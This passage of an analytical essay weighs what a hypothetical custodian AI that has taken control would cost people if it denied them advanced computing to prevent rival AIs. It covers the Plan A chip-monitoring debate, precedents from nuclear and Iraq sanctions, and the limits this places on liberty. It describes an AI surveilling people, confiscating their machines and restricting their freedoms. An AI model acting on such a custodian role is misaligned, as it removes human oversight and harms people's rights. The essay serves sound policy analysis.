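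The watch list would also grow over time if specialists were allowed to teach, because their students would learn some of what they know. If each specialist trained two successors and a generation lasted 30 years, a list of one million would pass a billion after 300 years. If the custodian forbade teaching, the list would shrink to nothing within a lifetime, but people would lose the freedom to teach.

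Krueger points out that chipmaking skill belongs to a team, and a team can hardly maintain that skill without clean rooms and precise tools. A custodian could therefore guard the tools and let former engineers teach whomever they liked. The same approach would not work for AI methods if people could own computers powerful enough for a rival AI, because anyone who understood the methods would already have the equipment. The custodian can tolerate lectures on machine learning only if it keeps people's computers weaker than that.

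### The dispute over Plan A

*AI 2040* recommends a policy called Plan A, which set off a public argument in July 2026 about whether controlling chips leads to controlling people. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly track AI chips and move nearly all of them into data centres that both could inspect. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities step by step, so that superintelligence arrived in 2040 instead of 2030.

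Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the plan, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. They want to solve the safety problem within a decade or two, because chips and methods would keep improving until a dangerous AI needed only the hardware of a university laboratory. Stopping that improvement entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions". A custodian could also hope to avoid such interventions if its lead grew so fast that a human-built rival stopped mattering.

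Some critics called the plan an Orwellian dystopia. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander replies that most of its rules are ordinary. Factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections, and either country would eventually be able to halt the chips. He compares this with US rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors can search. Doctors and patients put up with forms and occasional shortages, but hardly anyone else notices. He guesses that, in how annoying its regulations are, the chip industry would go from about the 50th percentile of US industries to the 95th. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

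Alexander also mentions the US ban on cocaine, which had much worse side effects: police raids without warning, sniffer dogs at airports and violent cartels. People who need Xanax can get it legally, so few turn to smugglers, whereas nobody can legally buy cocaine for pleasure, so smugglers supply it and the police search for them. Plan A resembles the rules for Xanax, because companies could still buy AI chips. Hardware denial at level 2 resembles the ban on cocaine, though it might need few searches, since hardly anyone wants a data-centre chip at home. Level 3 would probably create a much larger black market, because it would ban the gaming computers that many people already own and enjoy.

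Plan A could eventually affect personal computers too. It estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, and that nobody could arrange this in secret. If production seemed on track to reach about twice its present level, Plan A would consider tradable permits for consumer chips, or a redesign so that the chips could not train AI. Alexander expects the redesign and says nobody would lose a laptop. Some of his readers objected most to the redesign, because they did not want a computer with built-in limits on what its owner could do.

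A redesign would also be technically difficult. Games and AI both depend on multiplying tables of numbers, so a chip that can do one can usually do the other, though less efficiently. In 2021 Nvidia tried to limit how fast some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, but within weeks one of its own software updates accidentally removed the limit from the first such card. By mid-2022, outside programmers had found a way to bypass the limit fully. Engineers could leave out the circuits that make AI fast, but a lock that blocked only AI training would have to examine every program the owner ran. Like the ban on one sentence, it would require extensive monitoring to forbid very little.

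Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), argues that inspectors' taps on data centre cables would let governments see what people send to AI systems and what they get back. The critic points out that Plan A predicts nearly all of business and politics will run through those systems, so governments could read almost anything. The plan includes services that keep no record of users' requests, but the full guarantee of this covers at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. The plan allows up to 100 billion without the full guarantee, a million times as much. A government could also drop the guarantee and keep the rest of the plan.

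One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with much more private computing, and that the alternatives would be worse for privacy. The first point shows that the plan could be gentler, but it also supports the critic, because if the plan works with either more or less privacy, nothing in it prevents a government from choosing less.

Séb Krier, a former UK government official, objects more broadly that the plan gives the state the tools of deep repression, and that its checks are there to catch cheating by other countries rather than abuse by governments. The AI Futures Project quotes him in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) and answers that the US government can already look inside data centres and block a model's release. The taps would let the public and foreign governments see as well. The comparison is fair, but permanent equipment in every data centre would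 make an existing power much easier to use.

*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an essay written before Plan A in response to Sastry and colleagues, accepts that limits on hardware threaten individual rights least, whereas regulating algorithms means arresting people who publish papers or code. But its author expects a registry of chips to lead to much wider control, because states rarely demand detailed records of something and then leave it alone.

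### Which objections apply to a custodian

Krier objects that a state would gain power it did not have. A custodian already has effectively all power, so collecting chips would add little to its means of repression. The AI Futures Project's answer would not apply either, since people who could see everything the custodian did would still be unable to stop it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the United States and China would still have to trust each other's declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. A custodian could carry out its own inspections, so distrust between inspectors would disappear.

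The prediction about registries still applies, though for a different reason. Human officials may extend a rule to get a larger budget or to please a lobby, and a custodian may have neither motive. But it would have a reason to extend hardware denial whenever people's machines came closer to what a rival needed. People would also build the best machines its limit allowed, and it would have to decide whether to lower the limit again.

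The objections to locked computers apply no matter who is in charge. Games and AI would still use the same arithmetic, and owners would lose as much privacy to a custodian's lock as to a government's. A custodian could make a better lock than Nvidia did, but the custodian would have to understand more of what each owner was doing to tell forbidden programs from innocent ones.

Whether a custodian would read people's AI traffic depends on what it lets them use. Plan A requires access to data centres because people would go on using AI there, and inspectors would have to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. If people had no AI chips, there would be no such traffic to inspect. But the custodian might replace the machines it took with its own AI services. Everything people typed into them would then pass through its computers, and nobody could make it keep a promise of privacy.

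### Nuclear material, Iraqi imports and AI chips

Nuclear technology is the longest-running example of governments denying technology to other countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and let inspectors account for their uranium and plutonium. Supplier countries also restrict exports of equipment that could make bomb material. Even so, India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since 1970, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. That is a good result for diplomacy, but three failures would be too many for a custodian if each produced a rival AI.

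Nuclear controls expanded after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had been working secretly on a bomb, partly at a site they visited regularly. Iraq had enriched uranium with calutrons, large magnetic separators that the United States had abandoned decades earlier and largely declassified. A custodian that guarded only the best route to a rival AI could miss an old and inefficient one in the same way. Supplier countries responded to the discovery in 1992 with a list of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), such as precision machine tools and carbon fibre. From 1997 a new agreement gave inspectors access to more places.

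Most people have lost almost nothing to controls on nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras for watching that material. The controls have spread to teaching, but only for the citizens of two countries. In 2006 the UN Security Council called on countries to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that would help Iran's nuclear programme. In 2016 it barred teaching North Koreans a list of subjects that included advanced physics and computer simulation.

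People in Iraq lost far more to the trade restrictions that began in August 1990, days after the country invaded Kuwait. The Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq except for medicine and, in some circumstances, food. From late 1996 Iraq could sell oil to pay for civilian goods, but a committee had to approve most contracts, and any member could put a contract on hold. The United States placed most of the holds, often because the goods were dual-use. Chlorine, for example, purifies water but is also a poison gas. By mid-2002 the committee was holding up about $5 billion in contracts, including equipment for water treatment and electricity. The philosopher Joy Gordon, who has studied the committee's decisions, reports that in 2001 the United States held up childhood vaccines on the grounds that Iraq might use the cultures in them for weapons.

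These controls began as a nearly total ban and later narrowed. In May 2002 the Security Council adopted a list of dual-use goods more than 300 pages long and let most other civilian goods through, although it added items to the list that December. The team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no significant stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. It also found that the government had evaded the controls, raising about $11 billion through smuggling and kickbacks and buying parts for conventional weapons. The restrictions had apparently stopped the banned weapons programmes, their most important target, although inspectors who worked in Iraq until 1998 deserve much of the credit.

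Iraqis went without clean water and reliable electricity, and many became much poorer, though war damage and their own government's decisions also contributed. A widely quoted estimate of half a million extra child deaths was probably wrong. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that the Iraqi government had manipulated the survey behind it. Committee members lost little by blocking a harmless pump but risked disaster by letting a weapon through. A custodian judging the electronics in pumps and incubators at level 4 would be in the same position. Unlike the committee, it could build safe replacements and hand them out.

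US controls on AI chips have changed much faster. The October 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data slowly enough to comply, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 the United States restricted those chips too, under a formula that also covered the fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090. In January 2025 it announced controls on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, which would have extended the rules from hardware to information, but a new administration withdrew them before companies had to comply.

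In January 2026 the government also loosened some rules, setting terms for selling certain better chips to China. Alexander reports that chipmakers now have to check their customers and their customers' customers, certify how well those customers guard the chips, and have an outside laboratory test each chip. He cites these requirements to show that people who condemned Plan A had accepted similar rules without complaint. The customer checks also make a rule about chips into a rule about who uses them.

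The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, enough for 8,750 clusters of 16. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a student carried six AI chips from Singapore in his luggage. Chinese companies have also legally rented chips in other countries.

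Ordinary people in China have lost little directly, apart from the fastest gaming card, but some engineers have lost their jobs. Since 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help advanced chip factories in China, and some had to leave their employers.

None of these controls required governments to watch the general public, which supports Krueger's view. But governments kept the nuclear and chip controls mild by tolerating leaks. If a custodian could not tolerate 8,750 hidden clusters, it would have to search warehouses, homes and luggage far more thoroughly than the US government has.

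### A textbook, a reunion and a graphics card

A university textbook on neural networks explains methods that are already well known. A custodian would have taken those methods into account when it decided which machines people could own, so it could allow the book. US controls on encryption show how strange a ban on written information can become. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a book with many pages of printed code, but refused to allow the export of a floppy disk with the same code, even though anyone abroad could buy the book and type the code in.

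A new research paper is a harder case because it might suddenly lower the compute a rival needs. The custodian could leave the paper in print and take away more machines. Free publication would help the custodian, since it could read each paper the day it appeared. A ban would encourage researchers to keep their discoveries secret. But collecting machines takes time. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of fewer than 100 H100s may be quite hard to find, and people with the right method might finish training before the custodian found their machines.

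The custodian would therefore have to keep people's machines well below the danger point in advance. On the highest estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed for large training runs 50-fold. If people's machines were always at least a hundred times too weak to build a rival AI, the custodian could allow the publication of one more discovery that big and still have time to respond. People could still publish freely, but their computers would be much weaker.

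Thirty former TSMC engineers who met for a weekend might talk about old times or divide up the work of rebuilding a chip factory, and the custodian could not tell which without listening. If it knew where all the clean rooms and precision tools were, it could let them talk, because it would notice when they tried to get equipment. If it suspected that it had missed some, it would have a reason to send an informer. The engineers' privacy would therefore depend on how thoroughly the custodian had searched for equipment, including in laboratories that had nothing to do with AI.

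A traveller with a graphics card is the hardest of these cases. The card weighs about two kilograms and fits in a suitcase. At level 2 an ordinary gaming card is legal and nobody needs to ask about it, but at level 3 it is contraband. Airports already X-ray luggage, so looking for cards there would add little inconvenience, but most journeys are by road, where luggage is not routinely X-rayed.

If a rival needed 20 gaming cards, the custodian could let a traveller carry one, but it would have reason to check whether she was taking it to a house that already had 19. If one card were enough, as Byrnes expects, the custodian would have to find every card. Confiscating hers would leave her free to travel, but to find it the custodian might have to search every traveller's bags.

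## What people could still do without advanced computing

A custodian AI that took away machines would change what people could do, even if it never read their mail or searched their luggage, because so many ordinary activities depend on chips. How much people lost would depend on which chips it took, and most of the chips in a car or a hospital are very different from the ones that train AI.

### Older chips and advanced ones

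Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process with a length in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Kharon's *BIS report US companies lack visibility into Chinese-made legacy chip supply chains* describes older chips, also called legacy or mature-node chips, as 28 nanometres or larger.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, surveyed 97 companies about the older chips in their products. Its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* (2024) covers makers of aircraft, cars, medical equipment, industrial machinery and household goods. The average car in the survey contained more than 1,700 chips. When the pandemic disrupted the supply of chips, including older ones, the prices of cars, appliances and medical devices jumped.

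Advanced chips go into far fewer products, mainly phones, personal computers, games consoles, servers and AI systems. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue from processes of 7 nanometres or finer, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of the company's revenue, and smartphones brought in 21%.

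Many essential services could run on chips that a custodian would have no reason to take. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has flight computers with processors from about 1980. Banks ran cash machines and card payments on 1980s mainframes, and engineers ran national power grids before computers existed. Banks and grids now use faster machines, but they could go back to slower ones far more easily than an AI developer could.

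### Losing the large data centres

At level 1, people would keep every device they own but lose whatever needs thousands of chips in one place. That includes the most capable AI, the big search engines, video sites and social networks, and much of the software that hospitals and shops rent from cloud companies. The custodian could spare the non-AI services by closing only the data centres that ran AI, but it would then have to inspect what the computers were doing.

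Small data centres could replace some of what people lost. In early 2014, WhatsApp carried the messages of about 465 million people on about 550 servers, according to one of its engineers. At 500 watts each, those servers would draw 275 kilowatts, well under the one-megawatt limit for an uninspected site. People could still talk to their friends as easily as now because text takes very little computing power, but showing a film to ten million strangers would be harder because video takes much more.

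Science would suffer sooner than daily life. Weather centres forecast by simulating the atmosphere on supercomputers that typically draw several megawatts. AI can partly replace these simulations. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. But it starts from a detailed picture of the current weather, which weather centres also produce on supercomputers. Under level 1, forecasters would have to work with a coarser picture or ask the custodian for an exemption.

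Most people would keep their jobs. Data-centre workers and many AI developers would lose theirs, while translators and call-centre staff might get back work they had lost to AI.

### A decade back in hardware

Hardly anyone has an AI chip at home. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the price of an H100 as $40,000 and points out that any device costing less can't contain one. At level 2, people would miss the fabs that make AI chips more than the chips themselves, because the same fabs make phone processors.

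Heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* reports that Apple and MediaTek were using TSMC's 3-nanometre process for their phone chips while Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips were still made with the older 5-nanometre generation. Nvidia's next design, Rubin, is now helping to drive demand for the 3-nanometre process, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026). A custodian that closed every fab able to make AI chips would therefore also stop modern phones from being made, unless it made phone chips itself.

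Existing phones would keep working for some years, and people could replace them with models that used older chips. In 2016 both Nvidia's best AI chip, the P100, and the iPhone 7's processor were made with 16-nanometre processes. If the custodian closed those fabs as well, people would be left with the 28-nanometre process used for the iPhone 5s in 2013. That process can still produce AI chips. The first one Google designed for its own data centres was made this way and performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about a twentieth of an H100's speed. It could run models but was not built to train them.

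Krueger thinks consumers would hardly mind reversing a decade of progress in AI hardware. He argues that the main thing they would give up "is just AI", because phones and laptops haven't improved much recently. He is largely right about phones. People could use a 2013 phone to make calls, read the news, find their way around a strange city, take photographs and check a bank balance. They would miss better cameras and 5G, which arrived in 2019. Programmers would also have to write leaner software, since many of today's apps would barely run on such a phone.

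AI is already making consumer devices more expensive, which gives Krueger some further support. AI servers need a lot of memory, so memory makers have moved production away from phones and PCs. The research firm Gartner estimates that this will raise PC prices by 17% and smartphone prices by 13% in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *More expensive phones, PCs*. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that third-quarter revenue from DRAM, the most common kind of working memory, was up 369% on a year earlier, although shipments had grown only about 4%. Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*, describes the resulting fall in sales of phone processors. Samsung expects memory to stay scarce through 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in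 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026).

If governments closed the AI chip industry and left memory factories open, phones and laptops might well become cheaper for a while. But a custodian might use that memory itself, since it would probably want to build as many machines of its own as it could.

Krueger's phrase also understates the loss of AI. AI writes live captions for deaf people, translates for migrants and predicts the shapes of proteins for drug researchers. Some recent MRI scanners use it to get a clear picture from a shorter scan. At level 2, people could keep part of these benefits by running smaller published models on the gaming cards they still had, until the cards wore out.

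*Engineering the future*, a chapter from Keep The Future Human's long essay against building AGI, is more optimistic. It argues that people could get almost everything they want from AI through tools that are narrow, or general but no more capable than a person. It accepts that finding cures for diseases would take longer, which it calls "a real cost". But the essay assumes that a large AI hardware industry continues under caps on computing power. Scher and colleagues would likewise preserve access to current AI applications. Level 2 removes the industry, so patients and researchers would lose more than under either proposal.

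### Basic phones and old computers

Suppose the custodian at level 3 limited personal devices to a hundredth of a gaming card's speed, or about 8 × 10^11 operations per second. That would allow the iPhone 5s, at roughly 10^11, but not a current top-end phone, at more than 2 × 10^12. For a wider margin, the custodian could lower the limit to the speed of phones from 2000, which could do little more than make calls and send texts.

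People did a great deal with machines below that limit. Boeing designed the 777 entirely on computers in the early 1990s. In 2000 Jim Kent, a graduate student in California, assembled the first public draft of the human genome on about 100 ordinary PCs. PGP, a program that encrypts messages so that only the recipient can read them, ran on home computers in 1991. People could therefore still send private messages under level 3 as long as they could run such programs on their own machines.

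Hospitals would be a harder case. Many recent scanners contain graphics processors similar to those in gaming computers. A CT scanner takes X-rays from many angles and combines them into a picture of a slice of the body, and a faster processor can make a better picture from a smaller dose of radiation. CT doesn't depend on modern chips, since a London hospital scanned its first patient in 1971, but the early pictures were slow to produce and very coarse. The custodian could let hospitals keep their processors, but it would then have to check that nobody had removed one from a scanner. It could do this by inspecting the equipment, without looking at patients.

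The limit would prevent researchers from running most large simulations. Modern telescopes and particle detectors also produce far more data than old computers could sort, so astronomers and physicists could only partly use these expensive instruments. Film editors, animators and game designers would lose much of their work or go back to older techniques. Many other people would miss video games the most.

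### No programmable electronics

At level 4 the custodian would have to find every small controller, even the ones in washing machines, which would be difficult. In the BIS survey, 44% of the companies couldn't tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned factories, and some reported that chips often have no visible mark of who made them. Companies with such poor records would be little help in finding every programmable part. Many of the 1,700 chips in a car only sense something or regulate power, so the custodian would have to separate them from the programmable ones or scrap the whole car.

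A reader of Krueger's post replied that compute is as vital to modern civilisation as water, since medicine, finance, research and trade all rely on it. Another reader answered that Krueger wants to stop dangerous AI, not shut down all existing compute. The comparison is weak at level 2, where hospitals and banks would keep the older chips they mostly rely on. At level 4 it is nearly literal, because water companies use programmable controllers to run their pumps and measure out chlorine. If these all stopped on the same day, people would soon be drinking unsafe water.

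The comparison with water is less convincing over a longer period. Nobody can live without water, but about 3.8 billion people were alive in 1971, when Intel began selling its first microprocessor, and few of them had ever used a computer. More than eight billion people now depend on farms, ports and warehouses that use programmable machines every day. They might manage without those machines if the custodian took several decades and built replacements first. Otherwise, a great many people could die before older methods were back in use.

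After a careful changeover, people would still have printing presses, landlines, radio, film and the post. They could fly, though much less often. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970, when most airliners had few digital computers on board, and now carry around five billion a year. Cars would need carburettors again. Solar panels would be hard to connect to the grid because the devices that convert their current rely on digital control.

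Doctors would keep vaccines, antibiotics, anaesthetics and ordinary X-rays, but they would lose CT and MRI. Some devices, such as pacemakers, have simpler versions. The first pacemaker implanted in a person, in Stockholm in 1958, contained two transistors and no program. It soon failed, but the patient lived until 2001 with the help of later ones. A pacemaker without a program can keep the heart beating steadily but can't adjust to the heart's activity as flexibly as one with a program.

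Paid work would be plentiful at level 4, since banks and shops would again need many clerks. Most people would be poorer, because an hour's work would produce less.

### Computers on loan from the custodian

A custodian could give back much of this by supplying the computing itself. It might hand out sealed devices that run only the programs it approves, or terminals that are little more than a screen and keyboard connected to its own data centres. *The Great Recentralization*, a personal essay, treats Google's ChromeOS as already close to a terminal, describing it as a browser and a minimal operating system, with the AI model in a data centre.

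The standard objection to sealed devices comes from *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), by the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow. A law can ban hands-free phones in cars and the cars will still work, he argues, but nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. Computers are like wheels in this respect, because a machine that can run almost any program can also run the forbidden ones.

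Manufacturers therefore add software that monitors the machine and blocks whatever they haven't authorised. Doctorow calls the result "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". His examples include Sony, which shipped six million music CDs that secretly installed software to stop people from copying them, and Nintendo's 3DS console, which disabled itself if it detected changes its owner had made to its software.

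Doctorow's argument is strongest for devices that start out as general-purpose computers. A custodian could instead build circuits that do only one job, as a cheap pocket calculator does. A phone built this way could carry speech and text without software to watch its owner, because it couldn't do anything forbidden. But people would need a new device for each new use, and they couldn't write programs.

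Once the custodian allowed more flexible tools, people could again use them to run AI. In 2023 the software developer Ishan Anand put a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, into an Excel spreadsheet. It runs very slowly, but a custodian that approved a spreadsheet program would still be approving a way to run AI. It would then have to limit the spreadsheet's speed or examine what people typed into the cells.

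Limiting the amount of computing is the least intrusive way to deny people advanced computing. Keep The Future Human describes controls that manufacturers could build into chips. A chip could work only in a known place, connect only to other chips on a fixed list, or shut down after a licensed amount of computation.

None of these requires reading anyone's files. Lennart Heim, a co-author of Sastry's, similarly says in the interview *On the compute governance era and what has to come after* that a company renting out computing may see only how many chips a customer used and for how many hours. He thinks this information already helps regulators a great deal.

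A rough calculation shows that a limit could be generous. A laptop performing 10^12 operations per second for eight hours a day would perform about 10^19 in a year. If each person were allowed that much, 300 people would have to pool their allowances to match one gaming card running for a year, and about 6,000 to reach Byrnes's estimate for training a brain-like AI. The custodian could cut the allowance to a hundredth, raising those numbers to 30,000 and 600,000, and most people would not notice, because writing a letter or reading the news takes very little computation.

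The allowance would not be enough for many scientists. A chemist simulating how a drug binds to a protein may use the same arithmetic as someone training an AI, for as many hours. To grant the chemist more, the custodian would have to examine the program, or run the simulation itself and send back the answer. That answer might be better than any human laboratory could produce, but the chemist would have no independent way to check the calculation. Scientists might spend more time asking the custodian questions than doing research.

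### Why supplied computing costs people their privacy

People at terminals would have to take any promise of privacy on trust, and suppliers of AI already read some of what their customers write. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander describes the case of an attacker who killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. Months earlier, OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account over posts that described gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the authorities, and the company decided that the posts did not show a credible and imminent threat. It could make that judgment only because its staff could read the posts. A custodian looking for work on a rival AI would have to read just as much.

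Homomorphic encryption could give people some privacy when they use the custodian's computers, because it lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. In 2009, Craig Gentry became the first to show that this was possible for any calculation. A person would encrypt a file at home, send it to the custodian's data centre and decrypt the result. The method is often thousands of times slower than ordinary computing, which might not matter to an AI with most of the world's chips. The custodian couldn't see what a calculation was for, so it could only limit how much computing people used. People would need a small computer of their own to do the encrypting, since a sealed device from the custodian could copy the file first. They would also have to trust that a superintelligence hadn't found a way to break the encryption.

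A simpler way for the custodian to protect private letters would be to let each person send one megabyte a day that it could not read. That is about 500 pages of text, or ten minutes of speech at telephone quality. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, which would take one person about 550 years to send at that rate, or a thousand people sending different parts 200 days. People could write whatever they liked to each other, but members of an underground AI project could hardly train a large model together. They could still share a new method, because a method fits on a few pages, but hardware denial is supposed to leave people free to do that.

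People could use supplied computing and still have privacy, but only if they kept some weak machines of their own, which they could do at level 3 but not at level 4. The custodian would also have to set up a private system, even though reading everything would be easier.

### A protest in two cities

A group might want to hold marches on the same afternoon in two cities 300 kilometres apart, to demand that the custodian relax its limits on hospital equipment. The organisers would have to find supporters, agree on a date and a route, get some people from one city to the other, and tell everyone else afterwards what happened.

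At level 1, the organisers of a march would lose the big social networks, or at least the versions that run in large data centres. They could still set up a group chat on a small server and a website with a map. Live video would reach fewer people. Fewer strangers might hear of the march by chance, so the organisers would rely more on existing clubs, unions and churches.

Level 2 would make little difference on the day of a protest, though the phones would be older and the pictures worse. Egyptians organised huge protests in January 2011, when even the best phones were slower than the iPhone 5s. Enormous crowds still came out on 28 January, when the government shut down almost the entire internet and the mobile networks.

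With the basic phones of level 3, the organisers would use text messages and calls. Ten years before that month, Filipinos had used text messages to summon one another to EDSA, an avenue in Manila, to demand that President Joseph Estrada leave office. He left after four days of protest. A complicated plan is hard to discuss by text message, so the two groups would probably settle the details by telephone or send somebody by train.

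At level 4, people organising a protest would need leaflets, landlines and more time. In 1963 Bayard Rustin and a small staff organised the March on Washington in about two months, with telephones, letters and duplicating machines, and about 250,000 people came. Large organisations with offices in many cities backed that march. A few friends without such backing would find it much harder to fill two streets on the same afternoon, and if the police blocked one route, the friends would have no quick way to tell the crowd.

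If the custodian supplied everyone with terminals, organising would again be as easy as it is today, or easier. France tried something like this in the 1980s, when its state telephone company gave millions of households free Minitel terminals. In late 1986 students used the state-owned Minitel network to help coordinate a national strike against a university reform, and the government withdrew the reform that December.

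A less encouraging case comes from Hong Kong. In October 2019 Apple removed HKmap.live, an app protesters used to track the police, after Chinese state media criticised the company for allowing it. Apple said people had used the app to ambush officers. iPhone owners at the time could normally install only apps Apple had approved, so most had no other way to install HKmap.live, although its website still worked.

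The two-city group would depend on the custodian in the same way. The custodian might not care about a march, since marching wouldn't help anyone build a rival AI. But it would know the route, the organisers' names and everything they had said about the march, and that alone would keep some supporters at home. To avoid this, the organisers could meet in person and use the terminals only for the public announcement. They would then be organising much as people would at level 4, except that they could publicise the march better.

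The table shows the effects of the missing hardware after people have had time to adjust, and leaves out any searches the custodian makes to enforce the ban. "Harder" means people can still do the thing, but with more time, money or risk. The last column assumes that people have no other electronics, that the custodian approves ordinary uses, and that it refuses to carry messages it can't read.

| Liberty | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Supplied computing |
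|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to friends far away | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Harder | Untouched |
| Publishing to a large audience | Harder | Harder | Harder | Harder | Untouched |
| Meeting and protesting | Untouched | Untouched | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Travelling | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Harder | Untouched |
| Getting medical care | Untouched | Harder | Harder | Harder | Untouched |
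| Science with large simulations | Harder | Harder | Lost | Lost | Harder |
| Earning a living | Untouched | Untouched | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Running one's own programs | Untouched | Untouched | Harder | Lost | Harder |
| Sending private electronic messages | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Harder | Lost |

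## Whether liberties that an AI can withdraw count as freedom

Under hardware denial, a woman could take a train to another city, join a march and publish what she thought of the custodian AI. But she could do these things only because the custodian allowed them, and it could stop allowing them at any time. Philosophers have long argued about whether someone in her position is free, though their examples usually involve a slave-owner or a dictator instead of an AI. Some take freedom to be the range of things a person can do. Others care mainly about a short list of rights, and still others think that nobody with a master is free.

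### Counting what the custodian closes off

In a 1958 lecture, Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the absence of obstacles that other people put in someone's way, from positive liberty, control over one's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the example of a driver who turns left and then right. Nobody stops her, but she makes these turns only because she is addicted to cigarettes and desperate to reach the tobacconist before it closes. She has negative liberty but arguably not positive liberty.

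Negative liberty, or freedom as non-interference, depends on what people can do, regardless of who rules them. Berlin accepted that it has no necessary connection with any form of government, so people could in principle have a lot of it under a dictator.

A ban reduces freedom even if nobody wants to do the forbidden thing. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a slave could become free by giving up her desires. Defenders of negative liberty therefore count everything a person might want to do. Hardly anybody wants to enrich uranium or own a data centre, but a ban on either still makes everyone slightly less free. A custodian that persuaded people to lose interest in AI would not make them freer.

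Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have both tried to measure how much freedom a person has overall. In *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, Kramer (2010) separates unfreedoms from mere inabilities. A person is unfree to do something if he could do it without other people's interference. He is merely unable to run a mile in under three minutes, since nobody is stopping him. Kramer leaves inabilities out of the measurement because they are endless. For example, people can't fly round the galaxy once, twice, or any other number of times.

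Kramer's definition mentions only other persons, but that would be a weak reason to treat an AI custodian like a snowdrift across the door, which makes people unable to leave without making them unfree. The custodian would have chosen what to take away and could give it back. A child born two centuries after the takeover would still be unfree to own a graphics card, even if she had never seen one, because the custodian's earlier actions would be the reason she couldn't.

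Carter and Kramer count combinations of options that a person can exercise together or one after another. The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared a person's liberties to a railway, where some points open onto main lines and others onto sidings. Closing a junction cuts off every station beyond it, so losing one option can matter more than keeping many others.

Suppose a woman has 20 things she may do or not do, and one of them, owning a computer, is necessary for nine of the others. She has 525,312 possible combinations. If the custodian forbids something unconnected with computers, exactly half the combinations remain. If it takes the computer, only 1,024 remain, or one in 513. That single ban reduces her combinations about as much as nine separate bans on unconnected things would.

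A standard objection to counting is that the result depends on how someone draws up the list. In 1979 the philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Lights stop a London driver many times a day, while most believers worship in public much less often, so a simple count of restricted acts might make Albania the freer country. Taylor concluded that any sensible measure has to account for how important each option is. A defender of counting can reply that a red light blocks one road for a minute, whereas a ban on religion rules out festivals, schools, careers and everything people might have combined with them. This reply works in some cases, but deciding what belongs on the list still takes judgement.

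Kramer also points out that a law can forbid one act while leaving every step towards it legal. To make the act physically impossible, however, someone must either remove the things it requires or watch people and step in at the last moment. A custodian that can't tolerate a single rival AI faces this choice. Hardware denial removes the machines a rival would need, so people lose everything else those machines did for them.

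At level 1 each person loses little this way, but by level 4 the losses reach medicine, work and travel. Surveillance might then leave people with more options, since Shulman's drones would let them keep their computers. But surveillance would stop people from doing almost anything in private, including writing a letter, seeing a doctor or visiting a friend. Denying data centres therefore probably leaves people much freer than watching everyone does, though denying all programmable electronics may not.

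### The liberties on Rawls's list

John Rawls avoided most of this counting. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he listed the basic liberties that a just society gives equally to everyone: voting and holding office, speech and assembly, conscience and thought, freedom of the person, personal property, and protection from arbitrary arrest. He later treated freedom of movement as essential too. In his view, a government may limit a basic liberty only to protect basic liberties, never to increase wealth.

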